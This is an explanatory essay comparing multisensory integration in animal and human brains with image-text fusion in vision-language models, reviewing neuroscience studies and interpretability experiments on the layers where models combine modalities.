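# Multisensory integration in brains and fusion in multimodal AI models

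## What exactly is being compared?

Multisensory integration is the combination of signals from different senses, such as sight, hearing and touch, into one estimate, response or percept. Some AI models also take in more than one kind of input, and engineers call the combination of information inside these models fusion. One widely used type is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. A modality is a sense in an animal, or a kind of data, such as images, text or audio, in a model. A cue is a piece of evidence from one modality about a quantity or answer.

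Two cases show why people compare brains with multimodal models. At a ventriloquist's show, the audience hears the performer's voice come from the puppet's moving mouth. Bruns (2019), in *The Ventriloquist Illusion as a Tool to Study Multisensory Processing*, counts this among the classic examples in the field. In an example from *When Modalities Conflict* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a picture of a blue car is paired with a text that describes the car as red. A vision-language model (VLM) asked for the car's colour may well answer "red". Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, gave four models conflicting images and texts, and three followed the text more often than the image.

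In both cases two cues disagree and one mostly determines the answer. But the listener's answer is a position, which can shift part of the way towards the puppet, whereas no word halfway between "red" and "blue" would be a sensible compromise. The puppet's mouth and the voice also reach the audience through sense organs, while the caption is a sentence that somebody wrote. Whether differences like these matter depends on how the two systems work.

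### The brain in outline

Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through relay structures to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. They first reach the primary sensory cortices, which *How Senses Work Together* lists as V1 for vision, A1 for hearing and S1 for touch. They then travel to association areas, which receive input from several senses. *Multisensory integration in the mammalian brain* (Choi, Demir and colleagues, 2023) locates these areas in the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes. One much-studied area is the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain.

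The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, well below the cortex, helps to turn the gaze towards things. Neuroscientists first identified multisensory neurons there, in anaesthetised cats. These neurons sit in its deep layers, and many send their output to motor and premotor neurons in the brainstem and spinal cord, so signals from different senses can combine only a step or two before movement.

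Feedforward connections carry signals from the sense organs towards the association areas. Feedback connections run the other way, and lateral connections join areas at a similar level. Until a few decades ago most textbooks assumed that each sense finished its own processing before the senses met, a view that goes by the name "unisensory before multisensory". *Distinct Mechanism of Audiovisual Integration With Informative and Uninformative Sound* describes this view as still valid in part. The same study compared possible wiring diagrams for a visual detection task with an informative sound, and the evidence favoured three routes at once:

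- a two-way link between primary auditory and primary visual cortex
- convergence in temporal cortex, with feedback to the sensory areas
- a two-way link between primary auditory cortex and V3, a later visual area

Feedback makes it hard to sort brain areas into "levels". Choi and colleagues describe experiments in cats in which temporarily switching off two areas of cortex eliminated the multisensory responses of the superior colliculus, so this supposedly lower structure depends on higher ones for those responses.

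### A vision-language model in outline

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design as three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a large language model (LLM). The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The connector, or projector, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text tokens, which are words or pieces of words in vector form. The language model then receives the picture and the text as one sequence of tokens, usually with the image tokens first.

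This sequence passes through a stack of layers (36 in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B). At every position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer adds an update to that vector, so information from an early layer can persist until a much later one uses it. Part of the update comes from attention. The model compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at other positions, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted average of the "value" vectors at those positions. In the standard design, only attention moves information between positions, so an image token can affect a text token only through attention.

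Most language models restrict attention with a causal mask. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) gives the rule for a sequence of image tokens followed by text tokens:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The mask suits text generation, where later words do not exist yet. But if the question comes after the picture, the mask also stops image tokens from drawing on the question at any layer. The image tokens then form what *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) calls a "purely visual representation", which the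 software can compute once and reuse for any question.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by comparing the vectors of the image patches with those from the image shown alone. The measure was cosine similarity, on which 1 means the same direction. When the question came after the image, the average was 0.91, and the small shift came from the standing instructions that precede the image. When the question came first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the patches that moved most. A question can therefore change how the language model represents an image, but only if it comes before the image.

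Visual cortex isn't bound by such a rule, because feedback connections can bring later information back to it. A VLM of this kind has no feedback within one pass, so layer 20 cannot alter layer 5. The closest equivalent is that each word the model produces becomes a new input token.

Flamingo, a 2022 model, joins image and text differently. It leaves the image tokens out of the text sequence and uses extra cross-attention layers inserted into a language model. In these layers, the queries come from the text, while the keys and values come from the image encoder (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). A residual connection then adds the result to the text's own vector (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Llama-3.2-Vision is a more recent model that also uses cross-attention.

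The choice determines where the modalities can meet. In a cross-attention model, they can meet only at the layers where the designers added cross-attention. In a model that feeds image tokens into the main sequence, such as those in the LLaVA family, they could meet at any layer, and finding out where they do requires an experiment.

### "Early" and "late"

Both fields argue about whether combination happens early or late, and the words have at least four meanings.

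In neuroscience, "early" can mean soon after a stimulus or at an anatomical stage close to the sense organs. The two meanings often disagree. Raij, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Onset timing of letter processing in auditory and visual sensory cortices*, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of people who saw letters, heard letter names, or both. Primary auditory cortex began to respond to sounds at 25 ms and to visual letters at 65 ms. Primary visual cortex began to respond to visual letters at 48 ms and to sounds at 62 ms. But an interaction, where the response to the pair differs from the sum of the two separate responses, began only at 125 ms in auditory cortex and 133 ms in visual cortex. These areas are the earliest stage of cortex, yet the interaction began roughly 100 ms after the first signals reached them. The onset analysis rests on seven people, so the exact figures deserve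 some caution. Later anatomical stages can also combine the senses sooner. In an experiment by Naci and colleagues, summarised in *Multisensory perception and action*, higher-order regions in the temporal and frontal lobes combined sight and sound 100 ms before a sensory region at the back of the brain did.

For models "early" can refer to depth, the position of a layer between input and output. It can also refer to the point at which the designer joins the two streams, and here the literature contradicts itself outright. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, apply "early fusion" to LLaVA, because its streams join before the language model's first layer, and "late fusion" to Flamingo. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, apply "late fusion" to any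 image encoder connected to a language model, LLaVA's design included, because the image has already gone through a whole network of its own. They keep "early fusion" for models with no separate image encoder. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, mean something else again, namely the moment in training when image data first appears. Applied to three common designs, the definitions give these labels:

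| Design | Hoche and colleagues | Shukor and colleagues | Liew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and projector added to a text-trained language model (LLaVA) | early | late | late |
| Cross-attention layers added to a text-trained language model (Flamingo) | late | late | late |
| No image encoder, images and text in training from the first step | native | early | early |

"Early" means different things in the two fields, which makes it easy to draw a false parallel. Someone might read that sight and sound interact early in the brain and that LLaVA is an early-fusion model, and wrongly infer that LLaVA combines its inputs much as the brain does. The first claim is about timing in milliseconds, or perhaps about anatomy. The second is about the model's architecture, and it would be false under the definition that Shukor and colleagues use. Neither claim concerns the depth at which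 image information affects the answer, which Palacios and colleagues place mainly in the middle layers, for LLaVA as well as for other models.

Even layer depth in a model and anatomical stage in the brain, the closest pair, match poorly. Layers run in a fixed order, once each per pass, whereas cortical areas are active at the same time and send signals back and forth, so one area can take part in both an early and a late response.

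### Text is a code

When a person looks at a cup and holds it, light and pressure both come from the cup and carry information about its width in the same physical units. A caption instead consists of words, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) treats as indices into a codebook that a community shares and maintains. The link between word and object is arbitrary. An instrument can measure an apple's colour or hardness, but the apple has no measurable property that corresponds to the word "apple". Readers supply the meaning, and it varies between them. The paper cites a study that found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people.

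This changes what it means for a cue to be unreliable. In perception research, reliability is the inverse of a cue's variance, and experimenters lower it by adding noise, for example by blurring a picture. Text has no obvious equivalent of blurring. Zhang and colleagues made their texts harder by making them indirect, so that "the square is blue" became a statement that the square is the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. Understanding that statement requires stored knowledge and an extra step of reasoning, which is a different difficulty from sensor noise. A caption can also be clear but false, because its writer was mistaken, lying or describing another picture, and the wording may not reveal that it is false.

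The closest human counterpart to a caption conflict is probably reading a wrong label under a picture. Reading is a learned skill that reorganises visual cortex, and Xie and Alanwar trace its effects as far back as V1. The letters that Raij and colleagues used are also a learned code, since the link between a letter's shape and its spoken name is arbitrary. Sight and sound began to interact 40 to 56 ms later for letters than for plain checkerboards and noise bursts in the same people. Raij and colleagues leave open whether the learned association caused the delay or whether the letters and their names were simply more complex stimuli. Still, the delay is a reason not to assume that findings about flashes and beeps apply to words, even within one brain.

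### What would make a parallel substantive

Almost any two systems with two inputs will look alike from far enough away. Three tests help to separate a substantive parallel from a superficial one:

1. **Same rule.** The same manipulation changes the output in the same way in both systems. If an experimenter degrades one cue in steps, the weight on that cue should fall along a similar curve in people and in the model.
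2. **Similar steps.** The two systems reach the output through similar intermediate stages.
3. **A new prediction.** What is known about one system predicts something about the other that general statistics would not already supply.

The second test is needed because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception* describes a population of simple detectors that respond where sight and sound are correlated. Given a video of a ventriloquist, the population's activity follows whichever figure appears to be speaking, including the puppet. An observer who saw only the output could mistake this for an explicit calculation of how much to trust each sense.

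The third test addresses a rival account, on which any good learner that faces noisy cues will resemble a Bayesian observer. A Bayesian observer is an idealised reasoner that works out how probable each state of the world is, given the evidence and its prior expectations, and responds accordingly. If the rival account is right, people and models behave alike because they face the same kind of problem and it has one best solution. The likeness would then show only that both solve the problem well.

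The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose a learner has to guess a quantity $s$ from evidence $x$, and training penalises the squared error of its guess $g$. The expected penalty is

$$E[(g-s)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(s \mid x) + \left(g - E[s \mid x]\right)^2$$

The guess doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero when $g$ equals $E[s \mid x]$, the average of $s$ given the evidence, which is the Bayesian observer's estimate. If $x$ consists of two readings with independent Gaussian noise, and all values of $s$ are equally likely beforehand, this estimate is an average of the two readings weighted by reliability. If one reading has a quarter of the other's variance, it gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. Enough training on errors will produce this weighting without anyone building it in.

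Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, showed that this works in practice. They trained small generic networks on nine standard perception tasks, including cue combination, with only the correct answer as feedback, and the networks performed close to optimally. One network was trained on just 50 examples, in which the two cues never conflicted and were always equally reliable. When tested on conflicting cues of unequal reliability, it still shifted weight toward the more reliable cue over a 25-fold range of reliability ratios. *Conductance-based dendrites perform Bayes-optimal cue integration* reports a similar result for model neurons whose branches each receive one modality. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tested how language models estimate magnitudes from noisy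 cues and suggests that Bayesian-consistent behaviour "may emerge naturally" in capable ones.

This is a strong rival explanation, and it should be the default whenever a person and a model both do roughly the right thing. But the guarantee applies only to inputs like those in training. Orhan and Ma point out that beyond those inputs, behaviour depends partly on the network's inductive biases, meaning how it tends to extrapolate. In their networks, a more reliable cue also arrived as stronger activity, so the input itself indicated how reliable the cue was. A VLM lacks this advantage with text, because a false caption looks just like a true one. The same 2025 study of language models also found that high accuracy did not guarantee efficient cue combination, so a capable learner does not always end up Bayesian.

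Shared mistakes are better evidence of similarity between people and models than shared successes. If both give less weight to a blurred picture, the fact that this is optimal explains why. If both depart from the optimum in the same way and under the same conditions, optimality cannot explain the match. Researchers might then be able to use a finding about brains to predict an input that a model will mishandle.

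## How early do the senses meet in the brain?

The older view is that the senses meet late, in the association areas, after each primary area has processed its own sense alone. One reason for this view is that damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), or to the pathway that feeds it, impairs or abolishes sight, as *How 'visual' is the visual cortex?* (Pennartz, Oude Lohuis and Olcese, 2023) points out. But an area can be necessary for sight and still receive signals from the ears, so this evidence doesn't show that the senses meet late.

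### Single neurons in the superior colliculus

The multisensory neurons in the deep layers of the superior colliculus never fit this view well. *Predictability alters multisensory responses by modulating unisensory inputs* (Smyre, Bean and colleagues, 2023) describes overlapping maps of space in these layers, one each for vision, hearing and touch. An event in one place therefore drives the same patch of neurons, whichever sense detects it.

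The classic experiments compared a neuron's response to a combination with its responses to the parts. Meredith and Stein (1986), in *Visual, auditory, and somatosensory convergence on cells in superior colliculus*, found that many deep-layer neurons fired significantly more impulses, or spikes, to the combination. They called this response enhancement. Other combinations produced significantly fewer spikes, which they called response depression. The usual formula for enhancement, as it appears in *The normal environment delays the development of multisensory integration*, uses the better of the two single responses as its baseline:

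$$ME = \frac{CM - SM_{max}}{SM_{max}} \times 100$$

$CM$ is the mean number of spikes in response to the combined stimulus, minus the neuron's spontaneous firing. $SM_{max}$ is the same measure for the more effective stimulus alone.

Smyre and colleagues recorded 50 such neurons in two anaesthetised cats. On average, a sound alone produced 3.9 spikes, a light alone 3.6, and the two together 8.6. The formula gives an enhancement of (8.6 − 3.9) / 3.9 × 100, or about 120%. The combined response also slightly exceeds the sum of the separate ones, 7.5, which makes it "superadditive". Many researchers came to treat superadditivity as a sign of integration, but the review *Multisensory Interplay Reveals Crossmodal Influences on 'Sensory-Specific' Brain Regions* calls it "far from ubiquitous" even in the colliculus. Smyre and colleagues chose neurons that suited their question, so their sample overstates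 how common enhancement is.

The formula can give a positive enhancement even when a neuron hasn't combined its inputs. Suppose a light produces 2 spikes on half the trials and 6 on the other half, and a sound does the same, so each averages 4. When both come together, the neuron follows whichever input is stronger on that trial. Both inputs are weak on only a quarter of trials, so the neuron averages 5 spikes, which the formula counts as 25% enhancement. To allow for this, Smyre and colleagues drew one light trial and one sound trial at random, kept the larger response, and repeated the draw many times to get a baseline. The average enhancement over that baseline was 67%.

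Colonius and Diederich (2017), in *Measuring multisensory integration*, propose a stricter criterion. One input might be strong whenever the other is weak. The made-up neuron would then reach 6 spikes on every trial, an apparent enhancement of 50%, still without combining the inputs. They propose counting only what exceeds that level as integration.

Whether a pair of stimuli produces enhancement depends on when and where they occur. Meredith, Nemitz and Stein varied the delay between the stimuli in *Determinants of multisensory integration in superior colliculus neurons. I. Temporal factors* (1987). Enhancement was greatest when the peaks of the two responses overlapped, and it shrank steadily to zero as the peaks moved apart. At longer delays, the same pair often caused depression.

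So a neuron's responses to sound and light have to coincide, but the stimuli need not start together. In the cats that Smyre and colleagues recorded, a sound took 16 ms to drive a neuron and a light took 65 ms. Sound travels about 17 metres in the 49 ms between them, so on these figures a flash and a bang from an event that far away would start to drive the neuron at the same moment. Each response lasted over 100 ms, so the responses to nearer events would also overlap considerably.

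The spatial rule follows from the overlapping maps. A neuron's receptive field is the region of space where a stimulus makes it respond, and in these neurons the visual and auditory fields roughly coincide. Pairs of stimuli that are close together in space and time typically produce large enhancements, according to *Convergent approaches toward the study of multisensory perception*. A sound from somewhere else mostly activates neurons in a different part of the map.

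Meredith and Stein also found that the percentage gain was generally largest where the separate responses were weakest, a pattern called inverse effectiveness. Suppose a faint light and a faint sound produce 2 spikes each and 6 together, while a bright light and a loud sound produce 20 each and 30 together. The strong pair adds more spikes (10 against 4), but its percentage gain is smaller (50% against 200%). The usual interpretation is that an animal benefits most from combining its senses when each one alone might miss the event.

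There are duller explanations, though. A neuron near its maximum firing rate has no room to triple its output, and some researchers put the effect down to this ceiling. Dividing by a small number also causes trouble. If a neuron happens to fire little on the single-stimulus trials, the denominator shrinks and the percentage grows, so chance alone can produce some of the pattern. *Nonlinear response speedup in bimodal visual-olfactory object identification* cites a suggestion by Holmes that the classic findings may largely be statistical artefacts. That seems too sweeping for the colliculus, where lesions give independent evidence that the combination matters. Choi and colleagues review experiments in which cats with damage to the colliculus still turned towards a light or a sound, but the usual changes in this behaviour when the two came together had disappeared. (Kittens acquire the underlying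 neural responses only gradually after birth.)

Even in the colliculus, some processing happens within each sense before the senses are combined. Smyre and colleagues played the same sound three times at half-second intervals, and the response to a fourth was on average 52% smaller than the response to the first. When the fourth stimulus was a light instead, the response to it was not weakened. If repetition had changed the neuron as a whole, its response to the light should have weakened too, so the change must have happened in the auditory input before the neuron combined it with the visual input.

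### The rules outside the colliculus

Researchers have looked for the same rules in many other brain areas, with mixed results. The review by Choi and colleagues reports inverse effectiveness in the superior temporal sulcus, both for speech and for other objects. It also occurs for sight and touch in the monkey ventral intraparietal area, part of parietal cortex, where the timing and position of the stimuli matter too. Even neurons in the primary auditory cortex (A1) of rhesus monkeys show it. In *Nonlinear visuoauditory integration in the mouse superior colliculus*, Ito, Si and colleagues (2021) made large-scale recordings from that structure and modelled the population as a whole. Choi and colleagues cite this work as support for both inverse effectiveness and spatial matching.

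Other areas fit less well. In the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys, combining sight and sound lowers neurons' responses more often than it raises them, and faces paired with vocal calls have more effect than other pairs. Meaning also affects responses, but rules about place and time don't account for it. In 2000 Calvert and colleagues found that matching sights and sounds raised activity in the left superior temporal sulcus above the sum of the separate responses, while mismatched ones brought it below that sum.

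The Calvert experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow caused by the activity of very many neurons at once. A superadditive fMRI signal therefore isn't the same as a superadditive neuron, and it is unclear how well a rule about single neurons applies to it.

### Sound in visual cortex

These findings are largely consistent with the older picture, because the colliculus lies outside the cortex and textbooks already say that the senses meet in the association areas. Evidence from primary sensory cortex would challenge that picture more seriously, and the best-studied case is the response of V1 to sound.

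Anatomists have found wiring for such a response in monkeys, where fibres run directly from auditory areas to early visual cortex, mostly to the parts that process the edge of the visual field. Mice also have these direct fibres, and *Context-dependent signaling of coincident auditory and visual events in primary visual cortex* describes them as much stronger than the fibres from visual to auditory areas.

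Cunningham and Brang (2026), in *Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Superior Temporal Gyrus Evokes Rapid Responses*, review studies in which sounds changed activity in human visual cortex within 100 ms. The earliest responses, at the front of V1, came after only 30 ms. The signal's route can't be inferred from these short delays alone. It might come from auditory cortex, or it might bypass auditory cortex and travel through deeper structures.

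Cunningham and Brang avoided this problem by using direct stimulation of the brain, which bypasses the ear. They analysed recordings from 23 patients with epilepsy, made while clinicians sent brief pulses of current between neighbouring electrodes on the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex that contains auditory areas. Responses appeared in visual cortex as early as 18 ms after a pulse. They were concentrated in several regions, including the area near peripheral V1, where we would expect them from the monkey anatomy. So people have a fast route from auditory to visual cortex, either direct or through the thalamus, a relay structure below the cortex. However, a pulse of current is a crude substitute for a sound, and the experiment can't show what the route normally carries.

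In mice, sounds can change how V1 responds to an image. Choi and colleagues review work in which activity in A1 inhibited V1 and weakened its visual responses. In *A cortical circuit for audio-visual predictions*, Garner and Keller (2021) found that once mice had learned that a sound went with an image that mattered to them, V1 responded less to that image when the sound came with it. In other studies, sounds have strengthened visual responses. Pennartz and colleagues note that the direction of the effect depends partly on how loud the sound is and on whether there is anything to see. They also point out that head movements affect V1 much as sounds do, exciting it in the light and inhibiting it in the dark, which may complicate the interpretation of these results.

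### Sounds make mice move

That resemblance raises the possibility that a sound makes the mouse twitch and the activity in V1 accompanies the twitch. Bimbard, Sit and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex*, using 11 film clips of animals. They separated the videos from the soundtracks, then added a grey screen to the videos and a silence to the soundtracks, making 12 of each. Eight mice, with their heads held still, saw and heard all 144 combinations four times each, while probes recorded 640 neurons in V1 and cameras filmed the mice. Because every soundtrack was paired with every video, averaging over the videos isolated the part of each neuron's activity that depended on the sound.

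V1 did respond to the sounds. From the activity on a single trial, a decoder (a program that guesses the stimulus from the recording) identified the right soundtrack 18% of the time, compared with about 8% (one in twelve) by chance. But the response looked odd for an auditory signal. Its time course was much the same across neurons, and even across mice. The hippocampal formation, which receives little input from auditory cortex, showed a very similar time course, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two regions.

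The films suggested that the mice's movements explained this. Each sound triggered its own small movements, mostly whisker twitches, which were similar across trials and mice. A decoder using only these movements picked the right soundtrack 16% of the time, about as often as the decoder that used V1. The movements also preceded the V1 responses by about 28 ms.

Bimbard and colleagues then compared three models of the sound-related activity. The first used which sound had played, the second used face and eye movements and pupil size, and the third used both. The second predicted V1's average responses as well as the third did, so adding the sound did not improve this prediction. V1 activity also tended to differ between repeats of the same sound when the mouse moved differently. The second model could predict these differences (with a correlation of 0.39 between prediction and recording),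 which a model based on the sound alone cannot do.

In three more mice, Bimbard and colleagues cut the fibres between auditory and visual areas on one side of the brain. They estimated that the cut side received 2.5 to 4.8 times less input from auditory cortex than the intact side, depending on the mouse. If those fibres carried the response to sound, it should have been smaller on the cut side, but on average it was just as large.

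This is a serious problem for earlier work, because few of those experiments had monitored movements as small as a whisker twitch. Some had used anaesthetised animals, which can't whisk, but Bimbard and colleagues reply that internal state still changes under anaesthesia. They don't claim that the twitch itself must drive V1, since a change in arousal might cause both the twitch and the V1 activity. They also don't rule out auditory signals from auditory cortex. Their recordings came mostly from layers 4 to 6, roughly the middle and lower part of the cortex, and their mice had no task to perform. They might also have missed a signal that reached only a few neurons.

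*Triple dissociation of visual, auditory and motor processing* (2024) gives the most direct reply, separating the two kinds of signal by their timing. It reports that in awake mice the auditory part of V1's response began about 27 ms after the sound and came from auditory cortex. Activity that tracked face movements began only at about 80 to 100 ms. This later activity explained why V1 neurons seemed to prefer certain sound frequencies, so Bimbard and colleagues were right about a good part of the response. They may have missed the early part because they counted spikes in 30 ms steps, smoothed the counts, and analysed nearly four seconds of each clip. A brief signal at the start would contribute little over that time.

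In *Auditory cortex conveys non-topographic sound localization signals to visual cortex*, Mazo, Baeta and Petreanu (2024) imaged the ends of auditory-cortex fibres in the top layer of V1 in mice. They placed a loudspeaker and a light at each of 39 positions around the animals. Many of the fibre endings responded more to sounds from some positions than from others, and a decoder could estimate a sound's position from these responses.

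Movement is a poor explanation because the mice made much the same facial movements wherever the sound came from, and the decoder still worked in sessions without noticeable movement. The same study found what looks like the movement signal in a second set of fibres, from a neighbouring visual area. These fibres responded similarly to sounds from all locations, and their activity rose and fell with pupil size. So V1 seems to receive both kinds of input, by different routes.

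V1 doesn't appear to use sound location the way the colliculus does. The fibres' preferred sound positions were unrelated to the visual positions that the V1 neurons beneath them responded to. Sounds strengthened V1's visual responses equally whether or not the light and the sound came from the same place, so the spatial rule does not hold there. Mazo and colleagues suggest that V1 neurons might learn particular pairings of sights and sounds from this unsorted input, but they did not test this.

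In primates, the confound involves eye movements. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, recorded 900 units (single neurons or small clusters) in V1, V2 and V3/V3A of two macaques while the animals fidgeted. When the monkeys could look around freely, movement helped to predict the activity of 67% of the units. When they kept their eyes on a fixed point, so that the experimenters knew what image fell on the retina, the figure dropped to 5%. Most of the apparent effect of movement had come from eye movements changing the image.

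That makes it risky to extend the mouse result to people, but the evidence is indirect because Talluri and colleagues played no sounds. Their result also raises a new concern for studies of sound in primate V1, since people and monkeys tend to look towards a noise.

Zimmer-Harwood, Picard and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditory Cortex Distinguishes between Spontaneous and Sound-Evoked Movements* that ordinary sounds make mice whisk. Pure tones at 80 decibels triggered whisking on almost every trial if they were in the range that mice hear best, and tones at 50 decibels still had a measurable effect. This makes it harder to tell a neuron's response to sound from the effect of whisking. The obvious remedy would be to measure how neurons behave when a mouse whisks in silence and subtract that from the response to a sound.

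The recordings suggest that treating movement as a fixed quantity to subtract can go wrong. Of 6,359 neurons in auditory cortex, 399 changed their activity when the mice whisked spontaneously. Of those 399, 40% became more active during spontaneous whisking but showed no significant change when a tone triggered a nearly identical movement. Nearly the same movement can thus come with different neural activity, depending on what caused it. These neurons were in auditory cortex, and V1 may not behave the same way.

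### What "early" can mean

The dispute is about where V1's response to sound comes from. The size of that response matters just as much for the older picture, and it is much smaller than the response to video. In the mice that Bimbard and colleagues recorded, the strongest sound-related pattern accounted for 1.5% of the variance in V1 activity, compared with 17% for the strongest video-related one. The videos produced about 79 distinguishable patterns of activity across the neural population, and the sounds produced about 4.

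The number was zero for interactions between video and sound. As a population, V1 neurons added a small sound-related signal to a large visual one, with no sign of merging the two. *Triple dissociation of visual, auditory and motor processing* likewise found visual, auditory and movement signals in largely separate groups of neurons, and the visual signal stayed distinct when a sound accompanied the image.

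An experiment that Pennartz and colleagues cite suggests the same conclusion. Switching V1 off impaired the detection of visual stimuli but left the detection of sounds intact, so mice can hear without the auditory signals in V1. Whether those signals help mice see is still open, and the evidence they review is mixed.

An early sensory area can also become involved late in processing. In *Primary visual cortex BOLD responses to relative localization of sounds at 7T*, Riberto, Amadeo and colleagues (2026) scanned ten people who lay with their eyes closed and judged which of two earlier sounds had been further from a third. V1 became active during the third sound. In a model of the connections between areas, this activity came from a stronger influence of the intraparietal sulcus, an association area, so the signal had probably gone up the hierarchy and come back down. The sample is small,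 and they could not rule out arousal or eye movements as the cause.

The older picture is therefore only partly correct. Auditory signals can reach V1 within about 30 ms, and activity related to sound, arousal and movement is widespread in areas that textbooks once described as purely visual. But most of the signals V1 carries are visual. To show that V1 combines sight and sound in the stronger sense, experimenters would have to control for movement and find V1 neurons whose responses depend on the particular pairing of the two, as responses in the colliculus do. Human fMRI studies find combined estimates of location mainly in parietal cortex, well beyond V1.

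## At which layers do vision-language models combine image and text?

Published answers about where vision-language models combine image and text range from the first layer to the last few. They vary this much even though researchers can block any connection at any layer, run the same picture and question again, and compare the model's answers. Such tests are harder in brains. To test whether V1 depends on auditory cortex, physiologists have to cut fibres, and they can't cut all of them.

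Estimates of the layer differ partly because "combine" has several meanings. It can mean that information from the image reaches the positions of the text tokens, that the vectors for images and words become similar, or that the answer depends on both inputs jointly. These can happen at different layers, and most methods measure only one of them.

### Deleting the image partway through

The simplest experiment is to delete the image partway through the model's processing. In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) set the vectors at the image positions to zero at a chosen layer and measured the accuracy of seven models on six benchmarks of questions about pictures. Accuracy collapses if the model still needs the image tokens at that layer, and holds if the text positions already contain what the answer requires.

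Deletion in the shallow layers did great damage, especially at a few specific layers, but after about layer 18 to 20 it made little difference. The useful visual information has reached the text positions by then and may have arrived well before, so the result sets only an upper limit on the depth of fusion.

In four of the models, including LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy fell again when the deletion was made much deeper, around layer 29. Song and colleagues call this a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before deciding. The comparison is loose because a second glance takes in new light from the picture, while a deep layer receives only the vectors passed on by earlier layers.

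If the zeros persist through all later layers, deleting the image at layer 22 also removes it from layer 29. That deletion did no harm, so the drop at layer 29 can't come from lost visual information. More likely, the block of zeros is an abnormal input that disrupts the layer. If the experiment instead restores the image vectors after the masked layer, the drop could reflect real use of the image. But when Palacios and colleagues removed the image from LLaVA-1.5-7B in windows of five consecutive layers, a window at the end of the network had no effect. A late review of the image is therefore doubtful, at least in that model.

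Zeros are a crude replacement because a working model rarely produces them. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) used averages instead. At the chosen layers, they gave every image position the same average output, computed from 100 examples. They extended this replacement layer by layer, first from the input upwards, then from the output downwards. Qwen2.5-VL-3B tolerated it at both ends but not in a band around layers 14 to 21, out of 36. LLaVA-NeXT also had a sensitive middle. Replacing the computation at text positions harmed performance almost everywhere. The edges of the band are approximate because the tests used 100 questions per benchmark, so one changed answer moved accuracy by a percentage point.

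### Blocking the connections

Attention knockout is more selective than deleting image vectors, which removes the picture entirely. Only attention moves information between token positions, so setting the attention score between two groups of tokens to minus infinity blocks that route and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the probability of the original answer then falls sharply, the blocked route carried information the answer needed. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) took this method from work on text-only models and used it to trace how information moves between modalities.

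*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) used knockout on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes in sound and video as well as text. Blocking the flow from sound and video to the question tokens in the middle layers greatly reduced performance on every task, while blocking the flow to the last position, where the model produces its answer, had almost no effect. So information from sound and video reaches the answer through the question tokens. In tasks such as working out who is speaking, blocking the flow from video tokens to audio tokens also hurt performance, which suggests that sight and sound partly combine before either reaches the text.

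Knockout can miss a route that has a backup. If layers 7 to 11 all carry the same information, blocking layer 9 alone may not affect performance, so Palacios and colleagues used windows of five layers. They also used layer skipping, which blocks the route to the text and carries the image vectors past the chosen layers unchanged. If skipping lowers performance and knockout alone does not, the model is still processing the image separately from the text in those layers.

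The most damaging windows were around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision, which has 36 layers while the other two have 32. LLaVA-OneVision used layers from about 6 to 12 only for the image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 processed the image and transferred information from it to the text in the same layers.

In all three models, image vectors could skip the first six layers and performance fell by less than 10%. When text skipped even a few early layers, performance on language tasks fell to near chance. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble fragments into words and phrases, and that images don't need this step because an encoder has already processed them.

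Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCA*, disabled attention from text to image in LLaVA-1.5-7B one layer at a time and measured how far the model's output changed. The output changed most for eight of the 32 layers: 0, 1, 7 to 11, and 14. When text could attend to the image only in those eight layers, the model kept 93.5% of its usual score across four benchmarks, compared with 63% when it could do so only in the other 24. The model still kept 46% when text could not attend to the image in any layer, because a model can guess many answers from the question. The eight layers alone therefore added about 47 percentage points to this baseline, compared with 17 for the other 24.

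### Decoding what a layer contains

Other methods leave the model intact and inspect its vectors. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the vectors at one layer. The logit lens treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last and finds which answer would score highest.

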